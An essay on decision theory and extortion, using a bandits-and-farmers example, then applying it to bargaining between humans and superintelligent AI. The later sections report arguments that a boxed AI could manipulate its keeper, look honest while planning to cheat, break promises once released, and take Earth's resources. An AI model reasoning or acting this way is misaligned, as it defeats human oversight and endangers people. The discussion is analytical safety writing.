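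A commenter was uneasy with the claim that extreme threats don't count because nobody would carry them out. Someone who chooses a whole policy in advance may have good reason to commit to driving straight if the talks fail, because that commitment makes the other driver give way. On this view, dismissing the threat means judging it at the last moment, which FDT's supporters tell people not to do. The objection is fair, but the farmers can commit themselves too, and the commenter doesn't explain which side should back down.

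Repeated dealings make Nash's assumption easier to accept. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) defend his solution for players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. They say enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off setting. Bandits who pass the same farms every autumn might burn one farm's field so that the next farm believes their threats, though farmers who see them every year can build a reputation too.

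The same commenter suggested basing the disagreement point on what has happened when talks failed. This would be misleading in case B. Every observed failure would have happened at a gate and ended in a raid, which suggests a payment of 55. The record would omit the farms that bandits avoided because they expected a refusal.

### Paying for the loot but not for the damage

Appel later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". In its simplest version, one player can act and the other can only pay. The paying player offers just enough to make the other choose the action with the largest total payoff, and keeps the rest.

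When the bandits are at the gate and the farmers can only respond by paying, the farmers pay the value of the bandits' best alternative to a deal, plus a handful of grain so that the bandits prefer the deal. That alternative is worth 0 in case A, where the bandits would ride away, 10 in case B and 30 in case C. The payment covers what the bandits could gain by force, but not the part of their demand based on what a fight would waste. If the farmers can make the offer while the bandits are still at camp, the payments fall to 0, 0 and 15, because the journey would reduce the bandits' gain from an attack.

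| How to set the payment | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, bandits committed to attacking | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| Even split, bandits do what suits them at the gate | 0 | 55 | 65 |
| Even split, starting from what a known refuser would get | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| ROSE value at the gate | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| ROSE value at camp | 0 | 0 | 15 |

A reader objected that the ROSE value is hard on honest people. A baker who has made a loaf can give it to a customer or throw it away. Throwing it away is worth nothing to him, so under the ROSE value the customer should pay him one cent, and he can't make a living from that. If the ingredients cost a dollar, he has to get the customer to agree to pay $1.01 before he bakes.

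By the time the two sides negotiate, the baker has already bought the ingredients and the bandits have already made the journey. Paying them only as much as they could still get without a deal therefore discourages both baking and banditry. The farmers want fewer bandits, so this rule suits them, but they would want to pay a baker more. An even split gives the baker half of what the loaf is worth to the customer, but it also pays bandits more.

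When both players can act, the ROSE value is the average of two imagined games, one in which each player goes first. Whoever goes first chooses an action assuming the other will reply with whatever is best for himself. Appel proved that the ROSE value stays the same if we add buttons that let a player destroy the other's payoff without reducing his own. Under the coco value, such buttons are worth half the damage they can do.

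The proof does not cover harm that depends on how the target responds, which is why Appel describes the ROSE value as resistant to threats rather than immune to them. One example is the blackmailer's program, which publishes the information only if the target doesn't pay. If the blackmailer goes first, she starts the program and the target's best reply is to pay 1,000 dollars. If the target goes first, he refuses, and her best reply is not to start the program. The ROSE value averages these outcomes and gives her 500 dollars, whereas Nash's formula gives her nothing. It would still give her 500 dollars if publication did ten times as much harm, because it depends on how much she can collect.

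### Giving in some of the time

All these methods set a price that both sides are supposed to accept. In his LessWrong post, Mikhail Samin instead starts with an aggressor who has already named a price. His rule is to give in with a probability that leaves the aggressor slightly worse off on average than if they had behaved fairly. He also advises refusing when you know nothing about the other side's payoffs.

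He takes the idea from *Planecrash* and explains it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Suppose you are offered 4 dollars out of 10 and think 5 would be fair. The proposer would keep 6, so you accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than 5 on average, and would have done better to offer you half. You still get 4 dollars most of the time, whereas you would get nothing if you always rejected unfair offers. If the proposer offers you only 1 dollar, you accept slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

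A reader suggested the simpler rule of accepting an offer with a probability equal to the fraction of the money offered. Proposers would still do best to offer half. But you would accept 4 dollars out of 10 only 40 per cent of the time, so this rule wastes much more money than Samin's when a proposer's idea of fairness differs from yours.

In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the other loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 100. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average, which Samin treats as the fair result. If the other driver commits to going straight, you swerve about 97 per cent of the time. He then gets slightly less than 2 on average, so he gains nothing by committing. You lose about 4 on average, compared with 1 if you always swerved and 100 if you always went straight. One reader wondered how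 anyone could follow such a rule in public without being accused of gambling with lives.

To apply the rule to the bandits, we can treat staying at home, which is worth 0 to them, as the fair result. If they attack after every refusal, as the oath makes them do in case A, and the family pays with probability r, then coming to the farm gives them 50r + v(1 − r) − k on average. This is below zero when r is less than (k − v)/(50 − v).

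In case A the limit is 25/60, or 5/12, and in case B it is 5/40, or 1/8. The bandits' rounds break even when these shares of farms pay, and a single family can use the same numbers as its own probability of giving in. In case C the formula gives −15/20, which can't be a probability, so the family can't use the rule and does better to pay every time.

The family in case B can give in much less often than the driver in Chicken, because these bandits lose so little by attacking. The other driver loses 100 in a crash, so a 3 per cent chance of one is enough to deter him. When the family in case B refuses, the bandits lose only 5 sacks, because the loot nearly makes up for the journey. If bandits with the oath in case A lost 100 sacks every time they burned a field, the family could pay up to about 77 per cent of the time (115/150) and still make the trip unprofitable.

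How often a victim can pay also depends on the size of the demand. If the bandits of case B wanted only 20 sacks, the family could pay just under half the time. If they wanted fewer than 15, it could pay every time, because the payment would not cover the journey.

### Refusing at 14 sacks and paying at 16

The formula has an odd jump near the point where v equals k. If the attack value is 14 sacks, one less than the approach cost, the family should pay less than once in 36 times. If it is 16 sacks, the family should always pay. Few families could estimate another band's likely loot to within two sacks. The second method of setting a price also jumps, from a payment of zero just below v = 15 to about 57.5 sacks just above it.

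The jump occurs because the bandits either come or stay home. If the family is known to refuse, they stay away when v is 14 and it keeps 100 sacks, but they raid it when v is 16 and it keeps none. Nash's method avoids the jump only because it has the family pay about 57 sacks to bandits who would have stayed home if the family had a reputation for refusing.

Appel regards a jump like this as a fault in a bargaining rule, because one side should be able to make up for a tiny change in what the other wants with a small payment. Here a small payment is enough if the two sides talk before the bandits set out. A raid would leave bandits with an attack value of 16 only 1 sack better off after the journey, so they do better to stay at camp if the family sends them 2 sacks. The ROSE value at camp is v − k once v is above k, so it rises gradually from zero.

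A family that can haggle at the gate can also avoid most of the jump. When v is 14, its policy could be to offer at most 14.5 sacks. Bandits who had already come would accept, since attacking is worth only 14 to them, but 14.5 sacks is half a sack too little to cover the journey, so the policy gives them no reason to come. When v is 16, the family could offer 16.5, so the offer rises by the same 2 sacks as the attack value.

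The same policy beats both refusing and Samin's rule in case B. If the family always offers 12 sacks, bandits who know this stay home, as they would if it always refused. If some come by mistake, they accept the 12, and the family keeps 88 sacks. A family that always refused would have none left, and one that followed Samin's rule, paying 50 sacks one time in eight, would keep about 6 on average.

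This works only if the bandits are willing to take less than they asked for. A chief who has sworn to attack unless he gets 50 sacks cannot accept 12, so the family must again choose between paying the full demand and refusing. He has a reason to swear, because without the oath a visit to this family would never cover the cost of the journey.

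## Aggressors who pretend to be takers or turn themselves into takers

If farmers pay the raiders of case C and refuse everyone else, other bandits have a reason to pass for raiders, as Tyre complained. Some will bluff and then ride away if a family refuses. Others may change themselves so that they really would attack.

### Bluffers among the raiders

Suppose raiders and bluffers both demand 50 of a family's 100 sacks, and the farmers can't tell them apart. The raiders are the bandits of case C, who attack after a refusal. The bluffers are like the bandits of case A without an oath, who ride away because attacking would leave them worse off. A family that gives in keeps 50 sacks. If it refuses, it loses everything to raiders but keeps all 100 sacks against bluffers. If half of all visitors are raiders, refusing also leaves it with 50 sacks on average, so the two choices are equally good.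 If more than half are raiders, it should give in.

The bluffers spend 15 sacks on the journey and collect 50 when a family pays, so they break even when farmers pay 30 per cent of the time. The raiders come no matter how often farmers pay, since they end up 15 sacks ahead even when a family refuses.

Suppose the district has ten bands of raiders and forty bands that might bluff, each able to make one visit a year, and nobody can commit to a policy. If farmers always paid, all forty bluffers would come. Only one visitor in five would then be a raider, so farmers would do better to refuse. If farmers always refused, no bluffers would come. Every visitor would then be a raider, so farmers would do better to pay. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing what it does, farmers pay 30 per cent of the time and ten of the forty bluffers come.

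This outcome requires more potential bluffers than raiders. If there were only six potential bluffers, ten visitors in sixteen would be raiders even if every bluffer came. A family that refused would be left with 37.5 sacks on average, so farmers would always pay, and each band of bluffers would gain 35 sacks.

Bluffers also make raiders worse off. Without bluffers, farmers would always pay, and raiders would get 35 sacks a visit. When farmers pay only 30 per cent of the time, raiders have to fight the rest of the time, and their average falls to 21 sacks a visit.

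| What the farms do | Bands that come | Farmers' total loss in sacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 50 | 2,500 |
| Pay 30 per cent of the time, without a commitment | 20 | 1,000 |
| Always refuse | 10 | 1,000 |
| Commit to paying just under 30 per cent of the time | 10 | about 850 |

Without a commitment, the farmers lose as much as if they always refused. They do better if they can all commit to paying slightly less than 30 per cent of the time, because the bluffers then stay at home. The commitment is hard to keep, because once the bluffers have gone, any family with bandits at its gate knows they are raiders and would rather pay. If families start paying more often, the bluffers come back. When there are more than seven potential bluffers for every ten raiders, farms that can keep the commitment lose less than they would by always paying.

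The farmers could also look for signs that are expensive to fake. A raiding party needs enough men to win a fight, while bluffers need only a few to load the grain. Suppose a band of bluffers hires enough extra men to look convincing, at a cost of 20 sacks, which brings the total cost of its visit to 35. With those men it could also raid the barn and gain 30 sacks, so if the farmers refuse, it would now rather attack than leave. But it would not have hired the men for the loot alone, since a raid would leave it 5 sacks behind. The band is now in the same position as the bandits of case B.

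### Aggressors who really change

A chief can also change what he wants. Suppose the chief in case A, who loses 10 sacks by burning a field, comes to hate farmers so much that every fire is worth 40 sacks to him. His attack value is now 30, as in case C, and he will set out even if he expects every farm to refuse. Or he can send his nephew with orders to bring back 50 sacks or burn the field. The nephew has no authority to accept less, so he must refuse a family that offers 12. One LessWrong reader thought companies do something similar when they hire customer service staff who keep their jobs by giving callers nothing and never passing a call to a superior.

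In his post on giving in to threats, Samin advises treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener. By a stone he means a player whose behaviour is fixed, in a game where you know the payoffs. The commenter who brought up the boulder rolling towards a car thought this advice must be wrong. You would also get out of the way of a charging animal that was too stupid to think about how you reason. But if people give way to boulders and animals, aggressors have a reason to resemble them, or to avoid thinking about other people's reasoning.

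Samin replied that followers of logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes FDT, decide whether to swerve based on why the boulder is rolling. They swerve for a natural boulder because swerving doesn't cause more boulders to roll. They don't swerve for somebody who turns himself into a boulder because he expects some people to swerve, since that is a threat. They also pay their rent, because a landlord would evict them to make room for a tenant who pays. But they have to be sure that the landlord hasn't changed himself to make it look as if that were his reason.

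Under this rule, a demand still counts as a threat if the aggressor acquired the preferences behind it in order to influence his targets. The family should therefore refuse the chief who learned to hate farmers because farmers pay men who hate them. It should pay a chief who hates farmers because they killed his brother, since he is more like a natural boulder, even though both men have an attack value of 30.

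A participant in another LessWrong discussion considered a writer whose readers harass food critics. The readers aren't doing this to make the writer stop writing, so stopping would not encourage others to become readers who react the same way. The participant thought the usual reason for not negotiating with terrorists doesn't apply when the people doing harm aren't acting strategically, as long as nobody made them that way to get you to give in.

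The rule also covers the nephew. A reader of Samin's post argued that sending a minion changes nothing, because the real opponent is whoever sent the minion and benefits. The family should therefore ask what the uncle would have done if he had expected them to refuse.

Readers had a similar argument about an ultimatum game over 10 dollars in which one player is a rock with "$9" painted on it. The other player wants as much money as possible and so takes the remaining dollar. One reader concluded that the rock is more rational than the player. Another replied that a rock has no preferences and gains nothing from 9 dollars. If somebody painted the number and put the rock there to get the money, that person is the opponent, and the game began before the rock appeared.

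### What a family would have to know

To apply this rule, the farmers need to know what a chief wanted before he changed and whether he would have changed if he had expected nobody to pay. They can learn little about either at the gate. The participant in the food critic discussion limited the rule to cases where you can tell the difference and others know that you can. The second condition matters because a chief who thinks the farmers will mistake his acquired hatred for natural hatred still has a reason to acquire it.

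A group of aggressors can change without any of them deciding to. Suppose hot-tempered bandits prosper because farmers pay them, while calm ones give up and find other work. After a few generations, most bandits are hot-tempered. Another participant in the same discussion wanted to count evolution, including cultural evolution, among the things that can turn someone into a boulder. But he didn't want to say that someone whose shouting sets off a landslide was right to shout on the grounds that keeping quiet would be giving in to "rock terrorism".

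If the rule is about intentions, the hot-tempered bandits count as natural boulders. But there would be fewer of them if farmers had never paid, and in that respect they are like the photographers who can make a living only near the hotels. Asking whether payments increase the number of bandits seems more useful than asking what anyone intended, because refusing to pay can help only by reducing that number. Refusal would help slowly here, and families that refused in the meantime would lose their harvests.

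Samin suggested that if some agents could turn into animals, and you couldn't tell them from real ones, you might sometimes use a tranquilliser gun on a charging animal instead of getting out of its way. Similarly, the farmers can refuse some of the time when they can see that a band will certainly attack after a refusal, but not whether it consists of natural raiders or of case A bandits who have sworn an oath. The bandits have no reason to swear if farms pay less than five times in twelve. Paying slightly less often than that costs the farmers an average of about 79 sacks for each visit by natural raiders, compared with 50 if they always paid. This policy is worthwhile if there are more than seven bands that might swear for every twelve bands of natural raiders.

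The oath is worth swearing only if the farmers can see it. When a family refuses, a sworn band loses 25 sacks and a bluffing band loses only 15, so bandits whose oaths nobody could check would do better to bluff.

Samin adds that it doesn't matter whether someone who became a boulder did so with followers of logical decision theory in mind. That makes sense for farming families that decide together. A single family has less reason to refuse a chief who learned to hate farmers when he saw most of them paying. Unless the other families reason as it does, under FDT it should pay him, so Samin's rule is stricter than the theory behind it.

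### The same argument works for aggressors

So far the farmers have settled on a policy and the bandits have responded to it. But aggressors can commit themselves too, as Nesov pointed out, and a commenter under Samin's post thought both sides had the same reason to. Targets want to fix their answer regardless of what aggressors do, so that aggressors will leave them alone, and aggressors want to fix their threats regardless of what targets do, so that targets will pay.

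The table shows this for case A, with the farmers' sacks first and the bandits' second.

| | Bandits come only if they expect payment | Bandits have sworn to come and burn if refused |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers pay bands that have sworn | Depends on who settles first | 50, 35 |
| Farmers never pay | 100, 0 | 0, −25 |

Each side does best if it alone has committed to a policy, and both do worst if both have. Suppose that a side always gives way if it waits to see what the other does. Farmers who wait keep 50 sacks, so they should commit to refusing if they think fewer than half of the bands have sworn. Bandits who wait get nothing, so they should swear if they think fewer than seven farms in twelve never pay. If the farmers believe that one band in five has sworn, and the bandits believe that one farm in three never pays, both sides will commit and the field will burn, even though each side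 acted sensibly given what it believed.

Anthony DiGiovanni makes this argument in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), which is mainly about how advanced AI systems might bargain with each other. He is answering people who think it is enough to demand a fair share and follow a rule like Samin's. That plan works if the other party chooses its policy in response to yours. But you deliberately don't choose your policy in response to the other party's, so that it can't exploit you, and it may reason the same way.

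He thinks being updateless doesn't solve the problem. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. This can save it from foolish commitments, such as one made only because it hadn't thought of a fairer compromise. But if two such agents ignore what the other is demanding, they are back in a game of Chicken, where each has a reason to drive straight if it expects the other to swerve.

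A reader suggested that an agent might know another agent's source code and see that the other would reject a high demand. DiGiovanni replied that the same reasoning is open to an agent committed to a high demand, which can expect the other to see that it won't accept less. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, or the target might foresee that the threatener will carry out the threat and so give in.

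According to the post, if only one side can predict the other, the side that can't may have the advantage. A chief who could read minds would know that a family's vow never to pay was sincere. The family can't read his mind, so a secret vow of his own wouldn't influence them.

DiGiovanni doubts that intelligent agents will all work out the same way to bargain. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still describe the problem differently or pay attention to different evidence. They may also have to commit themselves before they are intelligent enough to agree. He still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, though he thinks people are too confident about it. One reason he expects this is that more of the agents they meet will accept a fair demand than a greedy one.

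### What might favour one side

The commenter under Samin's post thought targets might have an advantage because they can cooperate. Farms could agree to defend any member that refuses, or to punish bands that burn. But each family would prefer the others to do the fighting. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats resistance to extortion as a public good, which people tend to leave others to provide.

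Targets can also retaliate. In that post, Alice can spend 500 dollars to destroy Bob's money. If she demands 1,000 dollars from each of many people like him and carries out her threat against those who refuse, she makes money when more than one in three pays. If each of them has a button that would destroy 2,000 dollars of her money, and is certain to press it if she carries out her threat, each refusal costs her 2,500 dollars, so she needs more than five in seven to pay. They have to convince her that they would press it, but the post suggests that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion.

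A more philosophical argument starts from someone who doesn't yet know which side he will be on. If he is equally likely to be a farmer or a bandit in case A, he expects 50 sacks in a world without threats. In a world where bandits make threats and farmers pay, he expects 42.5, because the journeys use up grain. An updateless agent might therefore refuse to extort anyone, even after learning that it could. As the post says, its decision would have to be strongly correlated with other people's. The bandits would also have to keep caring about what looked best before they knew they were bandits.

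Other differences favour the aggressor. A chief can burn one corner of a field to show that he is serious, but a family has no way to show, at so little loss, that it would let the rest burn. In a clash, the bandits lose 25 sacks and the family loses 100. A family whose harvest has burned may not be there next year to benefit from its reputation, while the bandits can move on to the next farm.

### The player who nukes rocks

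Yudkowsky, quoted in the LessWrong question *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, has defended refusal by saying that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock, since it could behave like one. He makes an exception for opponents who want to punish a particular way of deciding and will accept a loss to do it. He argues that an agent gains from being able to respond to offers that benefit both sides, but not from being able to respond to threats.

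His example adds a third option to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ordinary game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the nuclear version, either player can also press Nuke, which gives both of them −100. If the players can read each other's programs, one can threaten a naive opponent with "Cooperate while I defect, or I press Nuke." Nobody would have a reason to press Nuke against a rock that always defects, so a player sets up this threat only because he expects the opponent to give in. An opponent who would give in would therefore do better by always defecting, like the rock.

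The person asking the question imagines a player who nukes the rock anyway. He thinks nuking the occasional rock is worthwhile because it shows his other victims that turning into a rock won't save them. He has also made himself into a kind of rock, one that always insists on winning. The question is whether a follower of logical decision theory should surrender to him.

Yudkowsky's example gives no payoffs for the other outcomes, so suppose that mutual defection gives each player 1, and that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Compared with mutual defection, the bully gains 4 from each victim who surrenders and loses 101 on each rock he nukes, so he needs at least 26 surrendering victims for every rock to come out ahead. If rocks are at all common, he loses more than he gains, and he would not have adopted the policy if he had known how common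 they were.

The payoffs also make it risky to be a rock. A player who surrenders to everyone gets 0, while a rock gets 1 from opponents who settle for mutual defection and −100 from a bully. Being a rock is better than surrendering to everyone only if fewer than one opponent in 101 is a bully of this kind. Yudkowsky's argument is strong if bullies check how common rocks are before they commit. If some have already committed, his exception applies, and a rock avoids the −100 only if it happens not to meet one of them.

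### Commitments that the other side can check

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, commitment can benefit both players. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that a promise by one player alone will not bring about cooperation, but two players can achieve it by each committing to cooperate if the other does too. A program can do this by cooperating only with programs whose code is identical to its own. DiGiovanni points out that a follower of CDT could use such a program, because the programs affect each other causally when they read each other's code.

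Bargaining is harder because the sides want different deals. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes how it can fail even when each player's strategy is part of some efficient outcome, because the strategies may be parts of different outcomes. This happens, for example, when farmers who never pay meet bandits who always burn. The paper studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties' representatives play that leave no party worse off than without the change.

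A surrogate goal is one such change. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an owner making an AI agent care as much about a substitute as about what the owner really values. A threatener can then get just as much by threatening the substitute, and if the threat is carried out, the owner loses nothing that matters. According to the paper, the threatener has no positive reason to switch targets if the agent responds identically to both threats. The owner could make the agent less likely to give in to threats against the original goal, but the agent might then behave badly towards a threatener who ignored the substitute.

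A surrogate goal can make a pure threat less destructive. If the farmers cared about a scarecrow as much as about the harvest, the bandits of case A might threaten to burn the scarecrow instead of the field. The bandits would have no reason to resist this change, because it would not harm them, whereas a vow never to pay would. A surrogate goal can't satisfy aggressors who want the loot itself, so the bandits of case C would still go to the barn for grain.

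The bandits would also have to believe that the family really cared about its scarecrow. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because it helps people who want to cooperate but also enables extortion. An AI agent that reliably carries out complicated instructions could be used to guarantee a treaty or, like the chief's nephew, to make a threat credible.

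*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements that use only commitments others can verify afterwards, such as a promise to play a particular strategy or to make a payment if a certain outcome occurs. A family's bond against paying bandits is one such commitment, because the neighbour who holds the bond can find out whether the family paid.

DiGiovanni gives an example of a promise that is much harder to check. Yudkowsky has suggested that two sides with different ideas of fairness could each make a series of concessions that leave both slightly worse off, until they meet at a deal that is wasteful but better than fighting. DiGiovanni imagines an AI that refuses to take part because it expects its opponent to back down without a fight, and fears that making disagreement less damaging will encourage the opponent to demand more. The opponent could promise not to demand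 more, but the AI could verify that promise only by knowing what the opponent would have demanded without the procedure.

Bandits make the same kind of claim when they say they would have come even if nobody ever paid. The farmers can't check this by watching the bandits at the gate, but they could learn something from a district where farms have stopped paying. Bands that keep coming there year after year are probably raiders, since bluffers would have given up.

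## An aggressor that needs nothing from its target

The bandits of case C ask before they attack because 50 sacks without a fight are worth more to them than a raid. A stronger aggressor may have no reason to ask. Suppose an army can take all 100 sacks from the farm without losses. Its attack value is 100, so an attack wastes no grain and a deal would save nothing. The army would prefer a payment only if it were more than 100 sacks, and the family has only 100. The even split and the ROSE value both give this army all 100 sacks.

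Writers on decision theory have mostly discussed this case as a question about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Their usual example is a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Since two followers of FDT can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without any means of punishing each other, some people have hoped that a superintelligence that followed FDT would also cooperate with humanity and leave us a few stars. Soares argues against this hope in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022).

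### Omicron's boxes

Soares begins with a variation on Newcomb's problem. An entity called Omicron puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in another. It tells the player that she may take either or both, and that it has already chosen whether to fill the first box. A follower of FDT would leave the thousand dollars behind in Newcomb's problem, but here she takes both boxes, because Omicron filled them without trying to predict her choice.

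She would leave the thousand dollars only if the money in the other box depended on her doing so. The dependence can be weak, since with these prizes she should leave the thousand dollars if a predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

For the same reason, she defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Soares allows for an exception when exploiting the rock would make other players treat her worse. Suppose one opponent in ten is such a rock, and the rest cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with the rock. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives 5. A player who exploits the rocks then gets 1.4 on average, and one who cooperates with them gets 3.

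Soares thinks that people who build a superintelligence they don't understand are like the rock. They will release it whether or not it will later treat them well, so it gains nothing by treating them well. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that even an indifferent AI would have a reason to kill people. Its reason would be the same as the army's at the barn, because it could use the Earth's matter and energy, including people's bodies, for something else.

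A policy of refusing threats can't deter such an AI, because the AI makes no demand that people could refuse. It takes what it wants by what Schelling called brute force, and the Earth is worth just as much to it as raw material whether people are known for giving in to threats or refusing them.

### The key to the box

Soares imagines a critic who says that people might have something to sell. Suppose the AI is shut in a box, with no way to act on the outside world, and one person has the key. The AI gets nothing if it stays in the box, but it gets half the universe if the person lets it out in return for the other half. That person seems better placed than the farmers, since the AI can't take anything until somebody opens the box.

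Soares expects a superintelligence would simply manipulate the keeper. He also thinks that in practice the decision would belong to an institution that releases the AI because a competitor is close behind. But he sets these problems aside and supposes the keeper has a free choice. The keeper examines the AI without fully understanding it and estimates a 50 per cent chance that it will keep its word. That would give people a quarter of the universe on average, which may be better than they can expect from the next AI, so the keeper opens the box.

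But the keeper would also have opened the box for an AI that was going to cheat. Every AI that looks the same to him gets out, and those that break their word get twice as many paperclips. Once free, the AI can see that he released it without knowing whether it would keep its promise, so under FDT it has no reason to keep it. A deal can work only if the keeper can foresee how the AI will decide later, when it is much more intelligent, and leaves the box shut if it would cheat.

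An honest AI would want people to be able to read its mind. But an AI has an even stronger incentive to look honest while planning to cheat. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in an obscure part of its mind, cooperates with beings capable enough to find it, and betrays people, who miss it.

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the argument in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the keeper to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth 10,000 dollars to her, a broken one nothing, and the price is 8,000. If she can't tell them apart, she should buy only if more than four in five of the cars on offer work. But the salesmen may be clever enough to see that she knows nothing about cars, and bring out the broken ones. They would sell a mechanic a working car, so she can't estimate her own odds from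 how they treat mechanics.

They don't think such deals are impossible in principle. Researchers at MIRI designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Another program, PrudentBot, defects against some programs that would cooperate no matter what it did, but cooperates with other programs that provably cooperate with it. But people can't prove what an AI will do in this way, and they would also have to prove what the superintelligence it becomes will do.

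The bandits in case C had a reputation to protect, which gave them a reason to keep their promises. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this reason disappears when one side becomes so strong that it no longer needs the other. European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. Some powers largely kept their agreements, and some rulers have been generous to foreign supporters they no longer needed. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute such behaviour partly to a human sense of honour, which they don't expect an AI to share.

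Even a keeper who could read the paperclip maximizer perfectly might not get much from it. A reader of Soares's post imagined that another laboratory was about to release an AI that wanted staples. If the keeper insists on half the universe, the paperclip maximizer can expect the other half. It would do better to refuse and let the second AI take over, if that AI would give it three quarters of the universe and keep a quarter for staples. Both AIs would gain, and people would get nothing. The two AIs would have to be able to predict each other, but if they could, the paperclip maximizer would need the keeper less than it seemed to.

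Soares thinks a keeper who could check an AI's promises could drive a much harder bargain. The keeper could leave the AI in storage unless it designed a successor that would use 0.1 per cent of the universe for paperclips and the rest for what people want. If it refused, he could try another AI. The same reader replied that every AI the keeper might try could follow a policy of rejecting anything worse than an even split, as people reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Soares's more basic point is that anyone who understood AIs this well could probably build one that wanted to help.

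### When people make the threat

The critic also suggests that people could threaten the AI. If they somehow survived, they could run many copies of the AI and give the copies low rewards unless the original had shared the universe. Soares calls this a threat, because people would be spending resources to harm the AI only to change its behaviour. He expects a follower of FDT to ignore the threat, so in this case a policy of refusing threats protects the stronger side.

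He allows that the AI might give in to people foolish enough to carry out the threat even knowing it would never work. But if the AI gave in to them, others would have a reason to damage their own judgement and hide the evidence, so that they could exploit the AI too. A chief who learns to hate farmers in order to collect grain is doing much the same.

One reader wondered whether the AI would be entitled to ignore people's threats, since in a sense it is threatening them too, and added that a threat is hard to define. By the tests described earlier, an AI that takes everything without asking isn't making a threat, because it isn't trying to get anybody to do anything.

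### Payment from people who survived

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi rejects the premise that nobody could offer the AI enough. He agrees that people can't get half the universe this way, so he asks for one planet. The AI would be compensated by people in possible worlds where humanity built a superintelligence that shares human values and then settled much of the universe.

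Those people would run many realistic simulations of societies about to build a superintelligence. If an AI took over a simulated society but left the people on its Earth alive and free, the simulators would give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise it could expect at most a server to run on. An AI that had just taken over the real Earth would not know whether it was in a simulation. It would give up one planet by sparing people if its world was real, and gain ten if it was in one of these simulations. If it valued every planet equally, sparing them would be worthwhile as long as it thought the chance that it was in such a simulation was more than one in eleven.

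Matolcsi designed the offer so that it wouldn't count as a threat. The simulators don't punish an AI that refuses, and most AIs would be glad that the simulations existed. The offer is trade by Christiano's test, because an AI known to accept such offers is better off. But Matolcsi thinks an AI so miserable that it regrets existing might see the creation of more AIs like it as a threat and refuse to give in.

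Sparing people could also delay the AI's expansion into space, so the AI may lose more than one planet. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of reach. If alien civilisations are expanding too, Matolcsi thinks the loss could be as much as one hundred-millionth. He believes that enough people would be willing to give up more than that to save their friends and families.

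Soares asked why simulators would reward an AI for being kind to people rather than for some other behaviour. Matolcsi answered that people's descendants are the most obvious candidates to simulate present-day Earth. In the comments, Soares replied that what matters is whether the worlds where people survive have enough resources to trade for people's survival in the others, not how many simulations there are.

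Soares and Matolcsi discussed this in terms of the many worlds that some physicists believe quantum events create. If worlds where people succeed are rarer than about one in 2⁷⁵, all the resources in them would not be enough to trade for a single star for people in the worlds that fail. Soares meant this as a threshold, not an estimate, though he guessed that saving a doomed world now would take more than 75 lucky quantum events. Matolcsi thought success could hardly be so rare, since chance affects who is born, who falls ill and which governments act. Soares agreed that 75 such events would very likely have been enough fifty years ago. But survivors whose history split from ours that long ago would have many other lost populations to rescue, and fewer resources to offer for us. Other AIs might also offer more than the survivors could.

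The survivors would also have to keep Matolcsi's promise after they were out of danger. One commenter compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money that way.

Another commenter thought the simulations couldn't improve on ordinary bargaining, because a victorious AI could run simulations of its own. He expected the side that would probably lose a fight to get a share roughly equal to its chance of winning. By this reasoning, a family with a 1 per cent chance of driving off the army could hope to keep about one sack. Matolcsi said that such a share would be enough for him, because a planet is a tiny part of the universe.

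### A taker that cares a little

Paul Christiano rejects a different premise, that the AI would care nothing about people. He thinks humans would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on the preferences of weaker creatures, even ones that couldn't return the favor. If an AI cared even a millionth as much as that, it might leave people enough to live well. Similarly, if the army's general would give up two sacks to keep the family from starving, he will leave it one sack to live on, whatever the family's policy about demands.

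Neither Christiano nor Matolcsi claims that the AI would be making a threat, or that people could protect themselves by refusing one. One reader of Soares's post thought he was right about large shares of the universe but had not shown that an AI would deny people a tiny one. Soares did consider a single star system, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. He thinks a superintelligence could become so confident that its keeper's decision hadn't depended on its own that even one star system would not be worth giving up. That argument concerns what the AI would gain in return, so it doesn't address Christiano's case, in which the AI would leave people something because it wanted to.

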